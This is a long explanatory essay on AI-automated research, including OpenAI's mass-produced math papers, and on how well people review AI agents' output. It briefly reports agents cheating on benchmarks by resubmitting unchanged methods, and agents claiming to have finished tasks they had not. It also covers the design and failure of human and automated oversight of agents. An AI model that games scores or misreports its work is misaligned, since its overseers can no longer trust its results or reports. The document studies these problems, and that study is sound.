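The contrast fits verifier's law, Wei's claim that easily checked tasks are easier for AI to learn. But the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because reducing one fault in a small model is a narrower job than writing an original paper, however each is scored.

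People had also done much of the open-ended work in Chen and colleagues' study before the agents started. They chose which faults mattered, decided what would count as lying or flattery, and validated the benchmarks. The agents still cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 monitored runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that research on making AI safe also includes important "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. On these tasks, people and agents might miss the same errors and wrongly conclude that a system is safe.

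### What the companies count

AI companies use agents in their own research every day and have begun to publish figures on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

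By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An intervention might be a new aim or a corrected file name, so the frequency of interventions doesn't show how much of the judgement was left to the agents.

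OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. This fits the claim that people do the planning, but it is weak evidence because the company counted tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. An agent could therefore make every important decision and still devote very little of its output to planning.

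Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, so people can still overrule it.

Both companies used AI to measure themselves. OpenAI had an AI system classify whether tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic had its own models make the ratings. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, judged that the earlier evidence on research automation in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Part of that evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size and the framing of its questions. The newer figures may be sounder, but the share of work that Claude leads does not measure how well it leads that work.

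### Teaching a model taste

Researchers use *taste* to mean the ability to tell which problems are worth solving and when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic tested part of this ability by comparing a model's choice of the next step in a research session with the choice a person had made. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

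The win rate rose from about half to nearly two-thirds within five months, which suggests that models can acquire taste. But the test starts in the middle of a project whose aim is already settled. Choosing a good next experiment is much closer to choosing a chess move than to deciding whether the project is worth doing. The result also depends on how Anthropic decided which step was better. Kirgis and colleagues note that a language model did the judging for a related figure, Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions.

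Kirgis and colleagues also suggest how training for taste might work. If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, its verdicts could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, and agents might then improve quickly. In their study, the reviewer built into the agents' own setup never recommended accepting a bad draft, but an outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early ones. Such a reviewer would also need to recognize good papers, not just reject bad ones.

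An AI reviewer would need verdicts to learn from, and human verdicts are noisy. In the NeurIPS experiments, about half of the variation in review scores was subjective. A model trained on those scores might learn what an average reviewer likes, including any fashions reviewers would later regret. That would help it meet present standards and judge by them, but it would do less to help a field notice that it has been pursuing one of Tao's 21 qualities at the expense of the rest.

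Acceptance by real reviewers is not much better evidence. Three papers written by a system called AI Scientist-v2 went to reviewers at a 2025 conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But a developer can easily generate and submit many papers, then mention only the successes.

### Hundreds of theorems at once

Mathematics gives AI systems an unusually clear standard, because a computer can check a proof written in a suitable form. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers that an unreleased model had written on 372 open problems. The company had posed about 4,000 problems and, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, published the results it considered significant enough. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63%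 of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

The most celebrated paper concerns the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function is a formula whose zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the line down the middle. Until now, mathematicians could exclude only a thin, narrowing sliver at the edges. The new paper excludes the parts of the strip beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8, which together make up a quarter of it.

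Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said a human who did this would win "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that even before this release, the mathematician Timothy Gowers had said AI systems had risen within a year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher.

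If even a modest share of the proofs are correct, machines can meet one of the central standards of mathematics on problems that people failed to solve for decades. There is now reason to doubt that solving such problems requires a human mathematician.

Some of the proofs have already failed. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because a sign error in one also affected the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more. Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal in advanced mathematics.

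### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs of the main results in 300 of 719 papers, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). The share of problems is lower, at 127 of the 372, or about a third, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

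That share will probably grow. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* still described research-level proofs as hard to verify without expert review. The company says that its model took 88 hours to solve another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and that writing and checking the formal version of the solution took another 17. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that AI's ability to write proofs in formal languages is changing mathematics.

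When Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. A person still has to confirm that the file states the right problem. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out "greater than 2", Lean would accept 2 as a counterexample, but that would not disprove the actual conjecture.

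When Leech and colleagues wrote, they knew of nobody who had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. The risk of a mismatch varies greatly between papers. The formal statement of the zeta result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition from Lean's shared library, which leaves little room for a mistake. Comparing a short statement with a textbook is nearly procedural, although the person doing it has to know the subject.

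Choosing definitions leaves more to decide than checking proofs. In 1970, mathematicians learned that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Whether an algorithm could do this for fractions remained open. One of OpenAI's papers claims that none can. Its proof avoids the step where earlier attempts got stuck, but relies on two other unconfirmed papers from the same release. Lean could check either argument, but it can't determine which version of the question is worth asking, or whether mathematicians should ask about some other kind of number next.

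A correct proof also does not show that its author has credited earlier work fairly. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten earlier results. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Some of the October papers also fail as explanations. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about some of the most prominent results. Its response described at least one of them as a serious hallucination, so either that proof or the model's assessment is wrong.

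People also have to decide how much a result matters, and they already use AI to help. Leech and colleagues note that the release claims to settle 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. In their own assessment, they ask whether each result is significant and original, whether it has led to further work, and whether it has any practical use. Leech's colleagues include Peli Grietzer, who argued that excellent work builds on excellent work and leads to more.

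The zeta paper does well overall by these criteria, but not on every one. Four other papers in the release already cite it, as does at least one later paper from outside the release. Leech and colleagues call it unprecedented if true, but they suspect that it contains few new ideas, because it mainly makes two existing methods compatible, and they see no practical use for it. A proof checker doesn't assess any of these qualities, but nothing about the criteria prevents a machine from applying them.

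### Mathematicians' objections

Many mathematicians object less to the proofs than to how the companies are using mathematics. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal published an open letter, titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. They warned that companies that test their models on open problems may shut down a line of research before it produces new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 others have signed the letter.

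Tao similarly said in September that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has matured (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mathematicians may then stop sharing promising ideas. The Leiden Declaration, described in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, warns that mathematicians could lose control of their research agenda if commercial interests or technical feasibility determine what they work on.

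The Association for Human Mathematics went further, calling the release a "demonstration of power" and asking mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI says it consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish and will pay for conferences to help people understand the results. That group has not endorsed the results.

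Thurston's early work on foliations suggests that machines are not the only cause of this problem. OpenAI could adopt some of his remedy, which was to explain his way of thinking and leave work for others. The objections are therefore good reasons to change how companies release results, but they don't show that a machine can't do good mathematics.

### If the shortfall is temporary

On one reading of this evidence, the remaining human roles are those that machines haven't learned yet. Leech and colleagues recall that five years ago AI systems struggled with primary-school word problems. AI systems may learn judgement as they learned proof, but later, because judgement is harder to check.

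OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. The Decoder summarises three possible futures that Anthropic has set out. In the first, progress stalls, which Anthropic thinks unlikely. In the second, people keep control of the direction of work but become far more efficient, so that 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors, at a pace that depends mainly on computing power. Anthropic sees itself in the second for now, and says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

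Opinion outside the companies is divided. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that at a July 2025 workshop, before most of these results, some observers expected fully automated AI research, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools. Much of the disagreement is about whether the tasks that are hard to automate will hold back everything else. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' time.

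The speed of recent improvement is the strongest support for this reading, but most of that improvement has been on problems that somebody else chose and could check. The rise from 51% to 64% in choosing the next step is more relevant, but it comes from two measurements by the company that sells the models.

Repeated shadow evaluations would provide a better test. Researchers could run one every six months with the newest models, using fifty papers instead of two and mixing in papers written by people so that reviewers couldn't tell which were which. If the agents' benchmark scores kept rising while reviewers kept rejecting their papers for poor choices of question and evidence, the shortfall would look much less temporary. If the gap shrank each time, research judgement would look like a less secure basis for a career. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and stronger models.

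### If taking part requires something more

On the other reading, a system could match every past judgement in a field and still not take part in it. One version of this view concerns ability. A model trained on past verdicts might disagree with practitioners on the next new case, like Wittgenstein's pupil, who added two correctly only up to 1,000. Changing a standard also means deliberately departing from past verdicts and persuading others that the change is an improvement.

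AI has caused mathematicians to reconsider their standards. They are arguing about how to cite machine-written proofs, what a publishable explanation looks like and whether an unread proof counts as progress. But AI can cause this change without taking part in the argument, just as cameras changed what painters valued without taking part in the argument over whether a painting should do more than copy its subject.

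It could count clearly against this version if an AI system proposed a new definition, or a new kind of question, and mathematicians adopted it because it led to good work and kept using it for years. But if people had picked one useful definition from 10,000 that a machine produced, much of the judgement might have been theirs. So far, the October papers answer questions that people asked, although some of the methods they introduce may turn out to matter more than the answers.

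Another version is about purpose. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) argues that theorems and proofs were always the residue of mathematical work, and that its product is human understanding. This view, which is close to Thurston's, could hold even if machines proved every theorem, so no test of ability could refute it.

Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgement, which requires a thinker to care about being right, and this leads to a similar position. Someone who holds either view should say so plainly rather than predict that machines will fail at the next hard problem. The reply to them is also about values, since an engineer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true may be happy with a proof that nobody understands and unwilling to pay for the understanding.

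Most workplaces can try a small version of the test for changing standards. The clinic, for example, could let its agent suggest changes to the handbook after each unusual case, and mix these with suggestions from staff without labeling the source. A year later, it could count how many suggestions from each source the staff still follow and can still justify.

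## How people review AI output under load

People may judge some things better than software does, but a review role is useful only if the reviewer exercises judgment. The makers of AI agents have unusually good data on whether reviewers do, because their products prompt users for approval many times a day.

### Commands and plans

Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 3% of its permission requests but 39% of its plans, according to the company's August 2026 figures. By June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

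The gap between 3% and 39% may exist because plans are flawed more often, not because people read them more carefully. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands were flawed, perfectly attentive reviewers would produce the same figures. Anthropic avoided this problem for commands by running an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run.

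The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while an automated check stopped 89% of them. Testers who saw the command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized how late the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have clicked through requests quickly from the start. The experiment also included no planted bad plans, so it didn't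 measure how many bad plans people catch.

Anthropic's evidence from real work is harder to interpret. An AI grader examined sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval included a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But people may have chosen manual approval for riskier projects.

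The survey by Wu and colleagues gives a better reason to think that people engage with plans. Asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% of developers said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command, though such commands may be rarer. Someone who asked for appointment reminders can compare a plan with what they wanted, but a request to run a database command gives them much less to compare.

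Approving without close review can be a sensible choice. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. But one of them described long exchanges with an AI as mindless, so a person can be busy with an agent without overseeing it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An approval record doesn't show which of these reasons applied.

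### Ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are poor at monitoring machines that work well. Designers automate a job because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask that person to check that the machine is doing it properly and to take over when it fails.

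Bainbridge saw several problems with this arrangement:

- Even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens.
- Skills fade without use, so the operator has less practice than before when the machine fails, usually in an unusual situation.
- People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. The first operators of an automated plant may have learned this in the years when they ran it by hand, but their successors won't have.
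- If a machine decides faster than a person can, using more information, the person can't check each decision. They can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators, because those operators intervene so rarely.

Suppose one in ten of the clinic's reminders contains a mistake. Someone who reads 200 a day will find about 20 mistakes and learn what they look like. If a better agent makes one mistake in 10,000 reminders, the same person will go about 50 working days between mistakes. They may then miss the one that matters, although patients are far safer overall.

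Mitchell and colleagues argue that Bainbridge's analysis applies to AI agents. They add that users often have to oversee an agent while doing their own work, and that stopping to check the agent delays that work. They also describe developers who take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan.

Bainbridge's account helps explain the testers' poor results, but not all the problems she describes apply. The testers' skills can't have faded much in one session. If the decline within sessions was real, it more likely came from attention and habit, as testers who saw one harmless request after another came to expect the next to be harmless too. Skill loss takes longer, so short experiments will miss it.

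### A second per claim

Employers can also design a review role that leaves almost no time for judgement. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organisation ProPublica described a system at the American health insurer Cigna. Software checked whether the test or treatment on each bill was on Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis. If not, it passed the claim to a doctor, who could sign off denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

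Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was simple sorting software that used no AI and sped up payment for routine procedures. It also said the system denied nobody care, because the review took place after treatment. But a patient whose claim Cigna refused could still face a bill.

Patients filed a proposed class action in California federal court in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without settling whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

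A doctor who approves 50 denials together may look at none of them, so the average of 1.2 seconds per claim doesn't show how long a doctor spent looking at each one. If the doctor only had to confirm that two codes didn't match, the software had already done that, and the doctor added little besides a signature. Deciding whether a patient needed a test would have required medical judgement, and nobody could have done it in that time. The signature might make the doctor a moral crumple zone, blamed for a decision they barely controlled.

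### Twice as many changes to review

Reviewers' workloads can also grow without anyone deciding they should review less carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues usually review before it joins the main version.

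After ten months, the company had nearly reached the goal and was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
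| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About half | About half |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This would be expected if people have a fixed amount of attention for careful review and let the extra work through. Output grew faster than people's capacity to check it, which is a small example of the measurability gap that Catalini and colleagues predicted.

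The workload may have grown more than the count did. Naito points out that a patent application with three claims and ten pages is far less work for an examiner than one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. At the company, the median AI-written change was 66 lines long, compared with 41 for other changes.

People may still have been exercising judgement despite these figures, since a reviewer can read every line and have nothing to add. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically, so part of the decline in human review resulted from a management decision.

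The developers didn't seem to trust AI-written code more than other code. In a comparison by He and colleagues of changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer to get through review. The problem therefore looks more like too much work than automation bias.

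Less human review also caused no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. The AI reviewers may have caught what people missed, or the comments people no longer wrote may have mattered little. The faults may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects, service failures and changes that make code harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

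Wu and colleagues found similar complaints among developers elsewhere. In their survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents write, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. More time would help reviewers keep up, but it might not be enough to help them spot those problems.

### Overseeing a biased adviser

People may oversee AI badly even when they have only a few decisions to make. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this by having 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany each make 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

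The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well. A third of the professionals decided alone, and another third got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

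The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Even when an AI rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

The advice still affected who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, while those with the generic AI favoured men and discriminated against Italian applicants. Biased advice can shift outcomes even when people follow it only slightly more often than chance, because it favours the same groups over thousands of decisions.

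These professionals rejected the AI's advice often enough to show that they weren't rubber-stamping it, but they rejected biased advice no more often than fair advice. An employer that only counted rejections would have been wrongly reassured. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a European Commission summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

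Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest some reasons. They put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, and complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. The experiment was limited because participants earned only a few euros and nobody's career depended on the choices.

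Other researchers have found people more willing to follow a biased AI. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and participants' choices reflected the AI's racial bias. Perhaps the European professionals were less willing to follow the AI because they could see applicants' education, income and interview scores, and had opinions about all of these. When candidates are equally qualified, a recommendation may be the only thing that distinguishes them.

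### Whether people improve on the machine

A reviewer's judgement can also make the results worse, as it did for most of the bail judges when they overruled an algorithm. Experiments on other kinds of work suggest that this is common.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with AI against the better of the person or the AI alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses came in tasks where people made decisions, while combinations did better than either alone in tasks where they created content. Working together also improved on both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better.

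The early results might have reflected weaker or less flexible AI, and the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had appeared in the earlier one. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination still did worse than the better of the two, by 0.35 standard deviations. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced that gap to 0.20.

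In the new analysis, AI alone was well ahead of people on decisions, but the two performed similarly on creative tasks. The earlier difference in how human-AI combinations did on the two kinds of task may therefore have had less to do with creativity than with who was better at the task. A person who overrules a much stronger decision-maker will often be wrong, while a writer can take one good paragraph from an AI and ignore the rest. The analysis's main results don't compare the combinations' losses between the two kinds of task, so they don't settle whether combinations still do better at creating than at deciding.

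AI agents did most of the new analysis, including searching for papers and extracting results, and the researchers checked only small samples. The experiments varied greatly, and few resembled a job in which someone reviews a machine's work all day. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also criticizes most controlled studies of oversight for using artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success.

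The results undermine the assumption that adding a human reviewer makes an AI's decisions more accurate, though a rejected loan applicant would still need someone to answer their complaint.

### When the software writes the analysis

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint about policing, argues that review has become harder because of what AI now produces. It contrasts older tools, which each did one job, with general-purpose models, which can attempt almost any task described in words.

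An older tool might estimate how likely someone was to commit another crime. An officer then decided whether the score made sense given facts the tool didn't have, such as that the person had just moved in with a supportive relative. The officer didn't have to check the calculation, and developers had already measured how often the tool was wrong.

A general-purpose model can read forty witness statements and write the summary that an officer would otherwise have written. Relins and Birks argue that the officer can find mistakes in the summary only if they know what a correct one would contain. If they already know this, the software has saved them little work, and otherwise they have to read the statements themselves, which is the work it was supposed to save. An organisation therefore can't get the full time saving and also have the summaries reviewed thoroughly.

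They add that fluent writing makes mistakes harder to notice. Good reasoning in a colleague's report is some evidence that the conclusion is sound, but a model can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

Relins and Birks's argument is strongest for omissions. An officer can check a quotation against the original in a minute, but if a summary leaves out the one witness who saw a second car, every sentence in it may be true. They overstate the dilemma, though, because checking work is often quicker than doing it, as Wei's sudoku example shows. An officer who reads five of the forty statements will miss some errors but may still discover that the summaries are unreliable.

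The older division of labour didn't guarantee good review either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment used narrow tools that graded each applicant and explained the grades, and they still couldn't correct the biased tool.

The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues offers some support for Relins and Birks. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. But this finding was exploratory and came from one of many comparisons, and experiments where people and AI split the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

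Relins and Birks also question the common advice to check high-stakes work more closely. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork to the officer who approves it, but months later a supervisor may rely on it to decide whether to act on a concern about a child's safety. The people in *Looks Fine to Me* who checked less when the stakes seemed low could misjudge the stakes in this way without being careless, because they couldn't know who would use the output next.

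### The role and the person in it

Employers might improve review by choosing more careful reviewers, and Wu and colleagues' survey gives this idea some support. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only about 2%. But these figures are about how much people delegate, not how carefully they check, and the two factors together left most of the variation unexplained.

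Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more carefully. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% reported often approving at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems where a failure could injure someone also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action. These results are self-reported, and developers who know the risks may just be more honest about their habits. Even so, relying on warnings alone would be unwise.

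The evidence points more strongly to several features of the role:

- *The reviewer has something to compare the output with.* People can check a plan against what they asked for. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of action without close review. Their general care in reviewing code made no clear difference.
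- *The number of items leaves time to think about each one.* Commented reviews stayed flat at He and colleagues' company while the workload doubled, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many requests.
- *The reviewer contributes something the software doesn't.* An officer who knows about a suspect's new home has a reason to question a score, but an officer who has read only the AI's summary has little basis for questioning it.
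- *The reviewer finds out which decisions were right.* The European professionals lacked this feedback, and Bainbridge thought that people couldn't develop a good understanding of a process without it.

The reviewer's power to refuse may also affect attention, but there is less evidence about this. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to try another approach when a user denies a request. A reviewer who refuses a command and then sees the agent try a different one may reasonably wonder whether refusing is worth the trouble.

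Most of this evidence is correlational. To test whether the role itself is to blame, researchers would need to assign similar people to different versions of it, plant mistakes in the work, and count both the mistakes people catch and the good work they reject. Until then, the case for blaming the role is strongest for workload, because He and colleagues followed one company's reviewers as their work increased. The workload explanation also fits everyday experience. The clinic's developer might spend the morning arguing against a plan to text patients before dawn, then approve the fifty-first database command of the afternoon without reading it.

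## Ways to keep an oversight role substantive

An employer can change how many items a reviewer gets, what the reviewer sees, and what happens when they refuse. Researchers have proposed dozens of such changes but have tested few on people who review AI agents. Much of the best evidence comes from older kinds of checking, such as reading X-rays and searching luggage.

### What overseers need

*Keeping an Eye on AI* defines oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe. Overseers can achieve this by taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, or working with it so well that the combination performs better than either alone. If the reminder software broke, the clinic's receptionists could take over with a telephone and a list of patients. They would also have to know something about the patient to catch a wrong reminder.

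Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see when to use it, control over their own conduct, and the wish to do the job properly. Laws on oversight deal mostly with power and knowledge. Overseers can also lose self-control when they are exhausted, or the wish to do the job well when it is dull.

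In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied what overseeing an AI is like by giving four groups of three specialists, from computer science or psychology, 82 student answers that an AI had graded. Each person had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes the AI was likely to make, or to make sure that borderline students got a fair grade.

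The participants then said what they needed and sketched better screens on paper. They wanted to know exactly what their task was, see how the AI had reached its grades, contribute something that mattered, and talk to other reviewers. Faas and colleagues connect these wishes with research on job design, which finds that people do better in work that is stimulating, lets them build skill and make decisions, connects them with others, and isn't too demanding. But these were the wishes of a dozen people after a short exercise. Nobody measured whether the new screens would help them find more errors, and reviewers who enjoy borderline cases could still miss a mistake in an easy one.

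Mitchell and colleagues have compiled more than twenty measures for people who oversee agents, from enforced breaks to planted mistakes. They expect no single measure to be enough.

### From single steps to plans

The most common proposal is to stop asking people about every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that people can't approve each action when agents carry out long sequences of actions. It recommends human decisions at points chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. On *PegasusAI Studio*, for example, a user can limit the agent to proposing changes, have it ask before taking riskier actions, or let it act without asking.

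*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people do much of their oversight before the agent starts. The person in charge writes down the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh when no rule settles a case, and when it must hand the case back. After the agent has acted, that person examines what it did and revises the document.

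Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's email. It declines some meetings because her diary is full and others because the request came late. Every refusal has a good reason, but by the end of the week most have gone to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about teaching and would never have chosen this. She could have approved each refusal without noticing the pattern, so reviewing single steps can miss problems that show up in a week's work.

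The proposal is philosophical, and Baum and colleagues report no experiment. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject far more plans than commands, but nobody has planted bad plans to measure how many of them users catch. Approving plans works only if the agent follows the plan and reports the result accurately. Baum and colleagues cite a test in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so someone still has to compare the plan with the record of what happened.

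### Software that sorts, radiologists who judge

The evidence for concentrating people's attention is much stronger in breast screening. Radiologists in screening programmes interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In many programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray).

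The Swedish MASAI trial tested a way to screen mammograms with fewer readings by radiologists. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group of 52,872, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group of 53,043, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious findings for radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

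| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If one mammogram in eight gets two readings and the rest get one, 1,000 mammograms need 1,125 readings, about 44% fewer than the 2,000 needed when every mammogram is read twice.

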